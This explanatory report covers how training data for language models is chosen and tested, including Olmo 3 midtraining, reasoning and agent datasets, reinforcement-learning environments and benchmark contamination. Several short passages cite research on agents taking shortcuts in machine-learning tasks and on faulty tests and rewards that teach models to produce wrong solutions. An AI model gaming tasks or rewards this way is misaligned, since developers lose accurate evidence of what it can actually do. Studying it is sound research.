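CraneMath is a rewritten version of FineMath4+, a collection of good mathematical web pages. An earlier project, SwallowMath, had shown that rewriting these pages made them much more useful, but it used a Llama model, whose licence puts conditions on any model trained on its output. The Olmo team therefore ran SwallowMath's prompt through Qwen3 32B, an openly licensed model, and turned 9.6 billion tokens of pages into 5.6 billion. A third source, MegaMatt, is a similar rewrite of another web collection. The remaining data is Dolmino Math, the mathematics portion of OLMo 2's midtraining mix.

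Ettinger and colleagues report their full mathematics results as points gained per billion tokens. Multiplying each result by the number of tokens in the run, in billions, gives the total change.

| Dataset | Tokens tested | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMATH, Python only | 0.24 billion | +5.0 | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| TinyMATH, conversations only | 0.90 billion | +11.2 | +13.3 | −1.6 |
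| TinyMATH, both | 1.15 billion | +13.1 | +13.9 | −1.9 |
| CraneMath | 4.34 billion | +18.5 | +27.4 | 0.0 |
| FineMath4+, before rewriting | 6.89 billion | +8.3 | +15.1 | +0.2 |
| Dolmino Math | 5.00 billion | +10.4 | +38.2 | −3.0 |

Training on CraneMath produced about twice the gain of training on FineMath4+, with fewer tokens. Both runs draw on the same collection of pages, so this is close to the comparison that the Nemotron-CC experiment lacked. Part of the gain may come from mathematics that Qwen3 added, such as missing steps, since a capable model asked to clean up a solution can also improve it.

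TinyMATH's Python data raised MATH scores by 20.7 points per billion tokens, compared with 4.3 for CraneMath. Measuring gains per token favors small datasets, because the first examples of any kind tend to help most. The Python data added 5.0 points by itself, but only about 2 when added to the TinyMATH conversations, so another billion tokens of the same material is unlikely to add 20 points.

The MMLU column shows that models trained on the datasets written most closely around a mathematics benchmark lost the most general knowledge, which Ettinger and colleagues call "overcooking". They still put all of Dolmino Math into the final mix, where it is the largest mathematics source. MMLU scores rose over the full run anyway, so the other data evidently made up for the loss.

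TinyMATH's gain on GSM8K is a good sign because the dataset wasn't written to target GSM8K. The finished models' results are more mixed. Olmo 3 7B scored 20.9 points higher than OLMo 2 7B on MATH but only 7.5 points higher on the held-out DeepMind Math. The benchmarks have different scales, and pretraining also changed, but some of the improvement on MATH is probably specific to problems like those in MATH.

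### Datasets that help one skill and hurt another

Reddit-to-Flashcards was meant to improve multiple-choice question answering. The team picked academic forums on Reddit and had GPT-4o mini turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, in seven formats for variety.

The new reasoning data came from two sources. For the first, called meta-reasoning, a model annotated existing mathematics and coding problems with their difficulty, possible approaches, common pitfalls and ways to check the answer. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini then used the annotations to write reasoning traces for particular tasks, such as recovering from a mistake or working backwards from an answer. For the second, a program generated puzzles, and traces were kept only if another program confirmed the answer.

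The table compares each dataset with its own web-only control. The Reddit runs used 10 billion tokens and the reasoning runs used 5 billion.

| Benchmark | Web only | With Reddit questions | Web only | With reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.6 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| ARC (school science) | 78.1 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Short written answers | 53.4 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
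| MATH | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 16.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 19.5 |

The Reddit questions raised MMLU by 3.2 points and lowered both mathematics scores. The 1.2-point fall on GSM8K is within the noise for a test of 1,319 questions, but the fall on MATH looks more reliable. The reasoning traces greatly improved mathematics and code scores and lowered MMLU by 1.5 points. The two web-only control runs differ by 8 points on HumanEval, so each dataset needs to be compared with the control from its own experiment.

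It isn't clear how much knowledge the Reddit questions taught. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) added MMLU-style questions to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine. Scores on MMLU's medical subjects rose a lot when the model had to choose a lettered option, but hardly moved when the evaluators compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer, so the model had apparently got better at the format. *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, from the open Marin project, found a gain of about two points on MMLU's science subjects from turning science pages into questions and answers, but it is also unclear how much of that gain came from knowledge. Scoring a model trained on Reddit-to-Flashcards in both ways would have helped to distinguish knowledge from skill with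 the format.

The team also rejected a lot of synthetic data. They kept only the question-and-answer pairs from Nemotron-CC's rewritten text. The other kinds did worse than natural web pages.

### Testing the whole mix

Datasets that work separately may not work together, so the team also ran integration tests. Each test was a full 100-billion-token midtraining run on a candidate mix of the best new and old datasets. The team ran five rounds, and Ettinger and colleagues give results for three.

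| Average score | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, base model | 49.7 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Science multiple choice | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Other multiple choice | 75.2 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Short written answers | 68.3 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Mathematics | 47.4 | 48.7 | 57.1 |
| Code | 23.4 | 24.4 | 27.7 |
| Filling gaps in code | 28.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| Overall, after a quick fine-tune | 35.2 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

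Mathematics improved most, by 9.7 points, nearly all of it after Round 3. The 1.3-point gain from Round 1 to Round 3 is harder to interpret, because when the team later midtrained the 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same data in a different order, the two copies differed by 1.4 points in mathematics.

Two other things affect the comparison. Before Round 5 the team removed documents that contained benchmark questions, which may have lowered that round's scores. The team was also still pretraining the model while it developed the mixes, and the starting checkpoint affects scores. The Round 5 mix scored 27.7 on code in this comparison and 31.2 in another experiment, probably because the other experiment started from a later checkpoint. If the later rounds started from a better checkpoint than Round 1, some of their gain came from pretraining.

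To check whether gains last, the team briefly fine-tuned the model on instructions after each integration run and tested it as an assistant. The last row of the table shows the results. Round 3 raised the base model's score by 1.0 point, but the fine-tuned model's score by only 0.1. Round 5 raised the two scores by a further 2.4 and 2.0 points.

In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining data for coding agents at NVIDIA, using a short fine-tune of 33 billion tokens and a full one of 100 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, the midtrained model led by 0.8 points after the short fine-tune and 3.8 after the full one. On the multilingual version, its lead shrank from 8.2 points to 3.7. The short fine-tune correctly showed that the midtrained model was ahead on both benchmarks, but it predicted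 the size of the gain poorly. The team still preferred it to base-model measures such as bits per byte, which had not tracked the results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide decisions.

### How much the skills compete

The Olmo team also trained on two deliberately unbalanced mixes. One had extra web text, questions and instructions, but no mathematics, code or reasoning traces. The other had extra mathematics, code and reasoning traces and kept some web text, but had no questions or instructions.

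| Average score | Question-answering mix | Mathematics and code mix | Final mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science multiple choice | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Other multiple choice | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Short written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling gaps in code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |

Ettinger and colleagues take this as evidence of real trade-offs, and it is in mathematics and code, where the final mix scored 3.5 and 4.4 points lower than the mix that specialised in them. But the final mix roughly matched the question-answering mix on questions and scored 30 points higher in mathematics. Leaving out a kind of data altogether lowers the related scores far more than giving it a moderate share.

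*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. It mixed about 200 million tokens of mathematics with two different amounts of web text. The score on a 200-question sample of GSM8K rose from 28.5 to 63.5 when web text made up 65% of the mix, and to 61.0 when it made up 88%. The sample is too small to distinguish those two results. The model needed the mathematics to improve, even though it was a minority of the mix.

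When the team removed the instructions and reasoning traces from the Round 3 mix and kept the total number of tokens the same, scores fell in every category, with mathematics dropping from 48.7 to 43.1. The data therefore helped the base model even before any post-training, although the reasoning microanneal had shown a loss on MMLU.

Other developers have found that mixes differ in which benchmark scores they lower. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared four midtraining mixes for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The developers chose a balanced mix with extra code because it was the only one that improved scores on every benchmark.

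### The chat tokens that took GSM8K to zero

The instruction data caused a striking failure. Assistants usually receive conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark the start and end of each turn. The team took the instructions from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project, and used microanneals to decide whether to keep the template.

| Format of the instruction data | GSM8K | CruxEval (predicting code output) |
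|---|---|---|
| No template or special tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Template with ordinary text as markers | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

A score of exactly zero is more likely to mean that the test broke than that the model lost the skill. The special tokens had not appeared in pretraining. After the microanneal, the model included them in its answers, and the scoring program could no longer find the result. The version that used ordinary text as markers shows that the layout itself did little harm. As in the BBH case, a developer who looked only at the score would have blamed the content of the data.

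The team removed the template and separated messages with blank lines. The model did not need to see the special tokens before supervised fine-tuning, when it has to learn them anyway.

That decision depends partly on when a developer measures the model. Singhal and colleagues did use a chat template in midtraining, for records of coding agents at work, which made up 10% of their mix. They compared models after fine-tuning, when the template is expected, and found that those records produced most of the gain. Ai2 also evaluates and releases its base models, and a base model that inserts chat markers into ordinary text is a worse product.

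### What a microanneal can miss

A microanneal tests one dataset against web text, so it can lead researchers to reject a dataset that would be useful when combined with others. Marin's team had this problem while preparing an 8-billion-parameter model. Its microanneals used 70% ordinary pretraining data and 30% of a candidate such as Wikipedia or scientific papers. None of the candidates improved benchmark performance over ordinary data alone. The team then tried 15% of the candidate and 15% FLAN, a collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, and most of the candidates did better than ordinary data alone. Using 30% FLAN without a candidate did worse.

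Marin's explanation is that web text includes multiple-choice questions and similar material, which papers and encyclopedias mostly lack, so replacing 30% of the web text removed practice that helped on the benchmarks, and adding FLAN restored it. Testing one source at a time would have led the team to reject both sources in the best combination. Yet when the team later added FLAN to the main model's training data at the end of a long run, its MMLU score went from 65.3 to 65.1. FLAN may have been more useful for making the short tests informative than for improving the model.

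Short runs can also rank datasets in the wrong order. Ostapenko and colleagues annealed a 7-billion-parameter model for between 2 and 75 billion tokens, with the candidate dataset always making up 10% of the mix. In medicine, web pages rephrased by a language model beat carefully filtered web pages in the short runs, but the filtered pages overtook them as the runs got longer. The researchers suspect that the rephrased text was too repetitive to stay useful. They recommend annealing at several lengths and fitting a curve to the gains. Each point on their own curves comes from a single run, and the rephrased data ran out early, so part of that comparison is extrapolation.

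Olmo 3's code data has a milder version of the problem. CraneCode is a set of Python files rewritten in the same way as CraneMath. Training on 5 billion tokens of it raised HumanEval by 5.0 points, about half the gain from the dataset it imitates. Training on 12.5 billion tokens raised it by 13.5 points. The standard microanneal had greatly understated how much CraneCode could raise HumanEval in a longer run, though a longer run also gave it more time to lower MMLU.

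Even a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens may be too short for some skills. Singhal and colleagues extended midtraining from 100 to 500 billion tokens and fine-tuned each checkpoint the same way. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 64.1 to 64.5, but the score on the multilingual version rose from 57.4 to 62.8.

Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. Ai2 developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Midtraining raised the average mathematics score by 36.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 21.3 in the larger one, which was already better at mathematics. Dataset rankings can change too. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found fairly stable rankings among ordinary web datasets, but MixtureVitae, a mixed collection, ranked near the bottom at 130 million parameters and in the middle at 1.7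 billion.

There is better evidence that such data works on other developers' models. The Japanese project LLM-jp (2025) used OLMo 2's midtraining data on two of its own models. GSM8K accuracy rose from 1.17% to 30.17% in the model with 1.3 billion parameters and from 14.86% to 59.06% in the one with 7.7 billion.

The integration runs also stopped before the end of base-model training. After midtraining, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on long documents so that it could handle longer inputs. Two thirds of the data in that stage still came from the midtraining mix, but the average mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.7 to 61.4 in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the long-document stage erased more than a third of the gain from midtraining.

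## Choosing problems, solutions and environments for post-training

In pretraining, a developer can use a well-chosen document as it stands. Post-training data consists of tasks, which require more decisions. For the discount problems from earlier sections, the developer could write 16,000 problems with one solution each or 1,000 problems with sixteen solutions each. The solutions could come from the strongest model available or a cheaper one, and the developer could keep or discard incorrect solutions. A diagnosis of the model's weaknesses, like the one CRAFT produces, helps the developer choose the subject of the problems but doesn't determine these other choices.

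### A thousand experiments on reasoning data

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on such choices. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's written reasoning and answer to each question. In each experiment, they changed one step in producing the data, generated 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. At each step, they kept the option with the highest average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, then moved on to the next step.

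| Decision | Option | Average score | Alternative | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of coding questions | Best 2 | 41.3 | Best 16 | 36.4 |
| Answers per science question | 16 | 36.2 | 1 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics answers to keep | A random half | 41.6 | Those a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |

The choice of questions made the largest difference. Among 27 sources of coding questions, the best and worst produced student models whose scores differed by 17.2 points. Selecting harder questions within a source also helped. For code, a language model rated each question's difficulty. For mathematics and science, a model answered every question and the researchers kept the questions with the longest answers. These filters beat random selection by about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code. Part of that gain may come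 from extra training text, since harder questions tend to get longer solutions and the experiments equalised only the number of examples.

Filtering the answers did not help. The researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. Training on all 63,200 did about as well as any filter, so they stopped filtering. The comparison in Sathiamoorthy (2026), *Data and Environment Curation for Post-training LLMs*, a talk by one of the OpenThoughts researchers, is uneven because the unfiltered run had twice as many examples. In mathematics, though, size does not explain the result, because training on a random half of the answers, the same number as in the filtered sets, still worked better than training on answers that a GPT model had judged correct. Checking answers may remove too many hard questions, which teacher models get wrong more often,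 and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain sound reasoning.

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 in all three subjects, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 23 points higher on JEEBench, which uses Indian engineering entrance exams. A developer therefore has to compare teachers by training students, because the model with higher benchmark scores can be the worse teacher.

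With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, including sixteen answers per question meant using only about 2,000 different questions. This did no harm, so a developer who is short of good questions can enlarge a dataset by asking the teacher the same questions again.

The final dataset had 1.2 million examples. The student trained on it averaged 55.3 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Four of the twelve were not used in the thousand experiments. The student led by 15 to 18 points on three of those, but on the fourth, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 10.2 and DeepSeek's model scored 12.4.

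Students also learn incidental details of the solutions. Sathiamoorthy describes a model that explains credit card recommendations for Credit Karma, a personal finance company. Many training examples mentioned a 0% interest rate, and a model fine-tuned on them could repeat that figure for cards with a different rate. The developers added tags to the examples so that the model would learn the form of an explanation instead of the numbers.

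### Demonstrations for agents

Many of the same researchers repeated the exercise for agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Here a solution is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's actions and their results. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 trajectories from each.

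The source mattered even more than for reasoning, and the best source depended on the benchmark. Training on SWE-Smith, a set of artificial bugs in real software projects, gave a score of 32.3% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified but 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line. Training on questions from Super User, a computer help forum, gave 13.3% and 10.9% respectively. Mixing the best four sources gave good results on both benchmarks.

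The finding about teachers also held up. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest candidate on the benchmarks but the worst teacher. Its students averaged 11.9, compared with 18.2 for students of the older GLM-4.7. Removing trajectories of fewer than five turns also helped, even when the amount of training text was kept equal.

The evidence for choosing hard tasks was weaker. Selecting the tasks that drew the longest responses from GPT-5 beat random selection by 3.3 points, but selecting those that drew the shortest responses also beat it, by 1.9 points. Some of the benefit therefore came from something other than difficulty.

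Scores levelled off between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories when the added trajectories were more solutions to the same tasks. A language model then rewrote the tasks from a source with only 997 of them into more than 21,000 versions. With these versions, a 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench over the same range. Rewriting tasks had brought no gain at 10,000 trajectories, so it seems to become useful only when the original tasks run out. Harder tasks also got more attempts in the larger dataset, which may explain part of the improvement.

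### Why reinforcement learning needs mixed results

For reinforcement learning, the developer supplies an environment, which is a set of tasks with a way to reward attempts. Since the model learns from its own attempts, it needs tasks on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

Many current methods have the model attempt a task several times and compare the attempts with one another. In the simplest version, each attempt gets an advantage:

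advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries the coat problem eight times, and a checker scores an answer of £100 as 1 and any other answer as 0.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
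|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | None to penalise |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, even though generating the attempts used compute. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This rescales the advantages in groups with mixed results, but the advantages are still zero in groups where all the rewards are equal.

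If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This chance is 99% for p = 0.5, 57% for p = 0.1 and 8% for p = 0.01. Making 64 attempts raises it to 47% for p = 0.01, but takes eight times the computation.

Reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 problems would be inefficient for both the Baidu researchers' targeted model and their untargeted one, because at most about 6% of groups of eight would be mixed for the targeted model and 0.4% for the untargeted one.

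A task's difficulty therefore depends on the model, and it changes during training. Developers can measure each task's pass rate with the current model, set aside tasks it always or never solves, and measure again later. *CURATEEVO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RODS that also finds tasks with mixed results during training and generates similar ones. Partial credit for progress can help distinguish between attempts that all failed. The reward still has to measure the right thing, because a badly chosen reward can spread an unwanted habit well beyond the tasks that use it.

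### Choosing environments by experiment

Raoof and colleagues also tested eight sources of reinforcement learning tasks. Each run used the same settings and started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on agent trajectories. Average scores across three benchmarks ranged from 14.1 to 21.7, a spread of 7.6 points, compared with about 2 points between repeated runs.

Most of that spread came from one source. The starting model averaged 15.1, and training on five of the eight sources changed that by about a point or less. The best source, pymethods2test, raised the average to 21.7, while the next best raised it to only 17.4. A long training run on a source chosen at random would probably have produced little improvement.

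The tasks in pymethods2test are competition problems rewritten as single Python functions, with automatically generated tests. They don't involve repositories or work across several files. Yet training on them raised the score on the SWE-bench sample from 23.7 to 35.7, while training on SWE-Smith, whose tasks are much more like the benchmark's, reached 24.3. The starting model had already learned from SWE-Smith trajectories, so it may have had little left to learn from that source. Raoof and colleagues attribute the success of pymethods2test partly to its moderate difficulty, and report that the model learned to replace long search loops with a short routine of exploring, editing and submitting. They did not vary difficulty while keeping the kind of task the same, which would have tested whether difficulty mattered.

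Training reward was also a poor predictor of benchmark performance. On a set of bug-fixing tasks, the average reward rose from 0.21 to 0.46, but the benchmark average rose only from 15.1 to 15.6.

Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes. On Qwen3-8B without agent fine-tuning, it raised the average score from 2.7 to only 3.6. Even with a suitable starting model, fine-tuning on more demonstrations may work almost as well as adding reinforcement learning. On a wider set of seven benchmarks, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 27.9, while fine-tuning alone on a larger dataset scored 27.4. Sathiamoorthy recommends weighing the remaining capability gap against the cost of closing it before deciding whether to add reinforcement learning.

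### CurateEvo: rewriting the curation program

In both OpenThoughts projects, people compared the options and chose the recipe. In CurateEvo, from Wang and colleagues, a coding agent does much of that work. Its curation strategy is a program that turns a fixed collection of recorded agent sessions into demonstrations for fine-tuning, tasks for reinforcement learning, and a memory bank of notes that the trained model can look up while working. Each round has seven steps.

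1. Run the program on the collection.
2. Train a fresh copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on the results, with the same settings every time.
3. Test it on a development set, made from a tenth of the collection and kept out of training.
4. Have a language model read each failed attempt and state what went wrong, where the evidence is, and how the curation program could address it.
5. Have a coding agent, running on GPT-5.4, rewrite the program to add, remove or repair examples that bear on the common failures.
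6. Have the agent rewrite it again to cut repetitive or unhelpful material.
7. Keep the new version only if it improves the objective, and otherwise return to the old one.

One common failure was acting on the wrong reservation or order after the situation had changed. This calls for training examples in which the correct one changes partway through.

The objective combines performance on the development set, P, with a penalty for the number of interaction turns in the training data:

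objective = P − 0.3 × tanh(log(1 + turns) / log(1 + 100,000))

If P is a fraction between 0 and 1, cutting the data from 100,000 turns to 10,000 lowers performance by about 3 percentage points.

The researchers ran three rounds on sessions that people had annotated, and separately on unannotated sessions with real users. The table shows average scores across three tool-use benchmarks. EnvScaler, which generates artificial environments, had the best average of the earlier methods they compared.

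| Method | Annotated sessions | Unannotated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without curation, Qwen3-4B | 24.2 | 21.8 |
| EnvScaler, with the larger Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 43.5 |
| CurateEvo, Qwen3-4B | 50.3 | 47.7 |
| CurateEvo without step 5 | 42.9 | 40.4 |
| CurateEvo without the memory bank | 47.6 | 44.5 |

Targeting the failures in step 5 accounts for about 7 of the 26 points gained over uncurated data. The rest comes from other parts of the system, such as having demonstrations at all.

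Wang and colleagues report that CurateEvo leads earlier work by 3.2 and 2.7 points, measured against the best earlier result on each benchmark separately. Without the memory bank, which helps the model during use and isn't training data, those leads become 0.4 and −0.5 points. CurateEvo would still lead EnvScaler by 2.3 and 1.0 points with a model half the size, so its training data is probably good, though not as good as the reported leads suggest.

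A program repeatedly rewritten to fix failures on one development set may end up suited only to that set. The main control for this is that the three test benchmarks come from outside the collection and were reportedly not used in the rewriting. Step 7 keeps whichever version scores best on the development set, so it protects against bad revisions but not against overfitting.

The paper gives some reason to doubt that the test benchmarks were kept separate from development. A graph described as development performance rises from 24.2 to 50.3 on the annotated sessions, and these are exactly the test averages in the table. The researchers also appear to have chosen the weight of 0.3 because it gave the best average on those three benchmarks, and in their description of the final program, the model retrieves notes that match "the current benchmark". This doesn't prove that the gains are false,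 but a fourth benchmark, scored once at the end, would have been much more convincing.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues also had coding agents propose a way to select data, train on the selected data and revise their approach. The agents matched strong published methods, but they needed a structured process for adapting existing methods, not just an open-ended prompt, to get reliable results.

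### The shortage of public tasks

All these methods need tasks. Hall, writing for Open Athena, which helps develop the open Marin models, argues that no public stock of tasks exists. Model developers could pretrain on the web, Wikipedia and open-source software, which people had built for their own reasons, but most human work leaves no record that would let a model attempt it again from the same starting point.

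Software is the main exception, because programmers save old versions, describe bugs and write tests. Even so, few of those records become usable tasks. SWE-bench collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a described problem and changed a test. About 80% of those then failed, for example because the software could not be rebuilt, leaving 2,294 tasks.

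Many of the remaining tasks were still faulty. When OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of them, they flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems. OpenAI published 500 as SWE-bench Verified, and a later audit found that roughly a sixth of those were broken too. Such faults also harm training. If the tests reject correct solutions, all eight attempts fail and the task looks too hard, while a model whose wrong solutions are accepted learns to produce more of them. Hall compares making tasks to manufacturing because cleaning up old records can't restore information that nobody wrote down.

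Marin's own results are a partial answer, because they show how far an open project can get without buying tasks. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, agrees that little good public data exists for reinforcement learning and says that other new labs buy closed datasets. Marin instead built its post-training data and software in the open and released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for each token. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size and about level with OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

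The pymethods2test tasks offer another way around the shortage. They all run in the same simple setup, so nobody has to reconstruct thousands of old software projects, and training on them still improved the repair of real projects. But this approach works because programs can test code automatically, so it helps much less with legal advice or negotiation, where both the situation and the grading are hard to record.

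The cost of experiments also limits who can do this work. Each 10,000-trajectory fine-tuning test by Raoof and colleagues took 160 GPU-hours, which a well-funded university group can afford many times over. Their main reinforcement learning run took about 1,100 GPU-hours on older chips, and they limited all such runs to 8-billion-parameter models because they lacked compute. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), by a researcher who now heads a post-training non-profit, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible for this reason, though funding could solve the problem. Lambert's *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) also lists open reinforcement learning environments among the field's most neglected research questions. Developers with money can already buy environments from companies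 such as the data company Surge AI, whose *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises ready-made tasks in software repositories, command-line tasks with hidden graders, and environments for office work.

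## Keeping an evaluation informative once it guides the data

Developers choose data by its effect on benchmark scores at every stage from web filtering to reinforcement learning, and this makes the scores weaker evidence. If a developer keeps whatever data raises the score on a set of 1,000 word problems, that score will probably rise even if the model gets no better at word problems in general.

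An evaluation that guides the choice of training data can become less informative in three ways. The training data may contain the test questions, which researchers call contamination. A forum page that reproduces a benchmark question with its answer is enough. Training may also teach the format of the test, so a model that has read many multiple-choice questions gets better at picking a letter without learning more about the subject. Or the developer may try many datasets and keep the one with the highest score, which partly selects for luck on those questions. Each problem needs a different remedy, and removing leaked questions fixes only contamination.

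### How Ai2 searched for leaked questions

A search for exact copies misses questions with small edits, and fully comparing every document with every question would take too long. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program called decon, which compares n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens).

1. Build an index of all the n-grams in the benchmark questions.
2. Sample n-grams from each training document at regular intervals and look them up. Most documents have no match and need no more work.
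3. After a match, expand in both directions and record which neighbouring n-grams occur in the same question. Drop a question once it has failed to match 11 times.
4. Calculate how much of the question the matching n-grams cover, giving rare n-grams more weight.
5. Combine this overlap with the overlap for the answer, and for the passage if the question has one. The usual weights are 0.75 for the question and 0.25 for the answer. Remove the document if the result exceeds a threshold, which the team set by reading examples.

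The overlap in step 4 is:

overlap = (total weight of the question's n-grams found in the document) / (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

Suppose the coat problem is a test question: "A coat costs £80 after 20% off. What did it cost before?" It has ten three-word sequences. Suppose also that the six that include the coat, the price or the discount each have a weight of 5, and the four ordinary ones, such as "what did it", each have a weight of 2. A copy that changes "coat" to "jacket" loses two of the heavier sequences but still overlaps by 74%, so the program would probably catch it. The program would probably miss the kettle problem from the midtraining section, which has a new object and new numbers and overlaps by only 21%.

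*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, notes that string matching can miss paraphrased test items. Checking for similar meaning is more feasible with a small dataset. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combined exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of meaning to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. Olmo 3's midtraining mix, by contrast, has 236 million documents.

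Even n-gram matching took several attempts. The first version of decon failed on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, because of a preprocessing fault. The tool also failed on DROP, which pairs short questions with long passages, until the team scored questions, answers and passages separately. They cleaned only the midtraining and long-document data, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

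### Mixed results from cleaning

Much of the contamination came from public datasets that other developers also use, such as FLAN and Nemotron. Some contained complete validation or test sets, with template text inserted between the fields. To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues compared two full midtraining runs, one on the cleaned data and one on the original.

Scores on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva MATH fell substantially after cleaning. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to zero with or without the leaked material. GSM8K had leaked in full, yet the model trained on clean data did better on it. Marin's developers had seen the same result and attributed it to the leaked copies being in a different format from the test. That is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance, because there was only one run of each kind.

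The falls in score are hard to interpret because Ai2 removed benchmark training questions from the data as well as test questions. Benchmarks often include a training split, which developers may legitimately use. Ai2 removed these questions because some of its evaluations used them to enlarge the sample. They included more than 60,000 examples from DROP, so the DROP score may have fallen because the model could no longer recall answers, or because it had less relevant training data.

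A third run that removed only the questions used for scoring could separate these explanations. If it scored the same as the fully cleaned run, the original score depended on leaked answers. If it scored the same as the uncleaned run, the practice questions explained the difference. This would not work for a benchmark scored partly on its own training split, because the practice questions are also test questions.

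### Practising the format of the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied what happens when models have had different amounts of practice at the kind of task in a test. They compared 56 base models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions and question-answering text to pretraining. They fitted this formula:

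accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

One correction is to give every model the same task-specific training before testing it. Each model was fine-tuned on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead over older ones then became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks.

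The evidence about format is strongest for multiple choice. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer, but they had a large lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options. The lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers switched from lettered options to comparing the probabilities of the answer text. Memorising the questions is a poor explanation for a lead that depends on how the options are presented.

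The result for GSM8K is less clear, because 600,000 mathematics problems teach mathematics as well as a format. If a developer had put good mathematics data into pretraining, this correction would hide the benefit. The result shows that fine-tuning with little compute can produce the same gain, but the newer models may still have been better at mathematics.

More pretraining compute still gave higher scores, and the best score for a given amount of compute had still improved since November 2023, but only by about a sixth as much as it had seemed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that "higher quality" web datasets may do well partly because they contain more text resembling the tests. This could account for some of the 12.0x gain from newer text collections in the first section's experiment, which used mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

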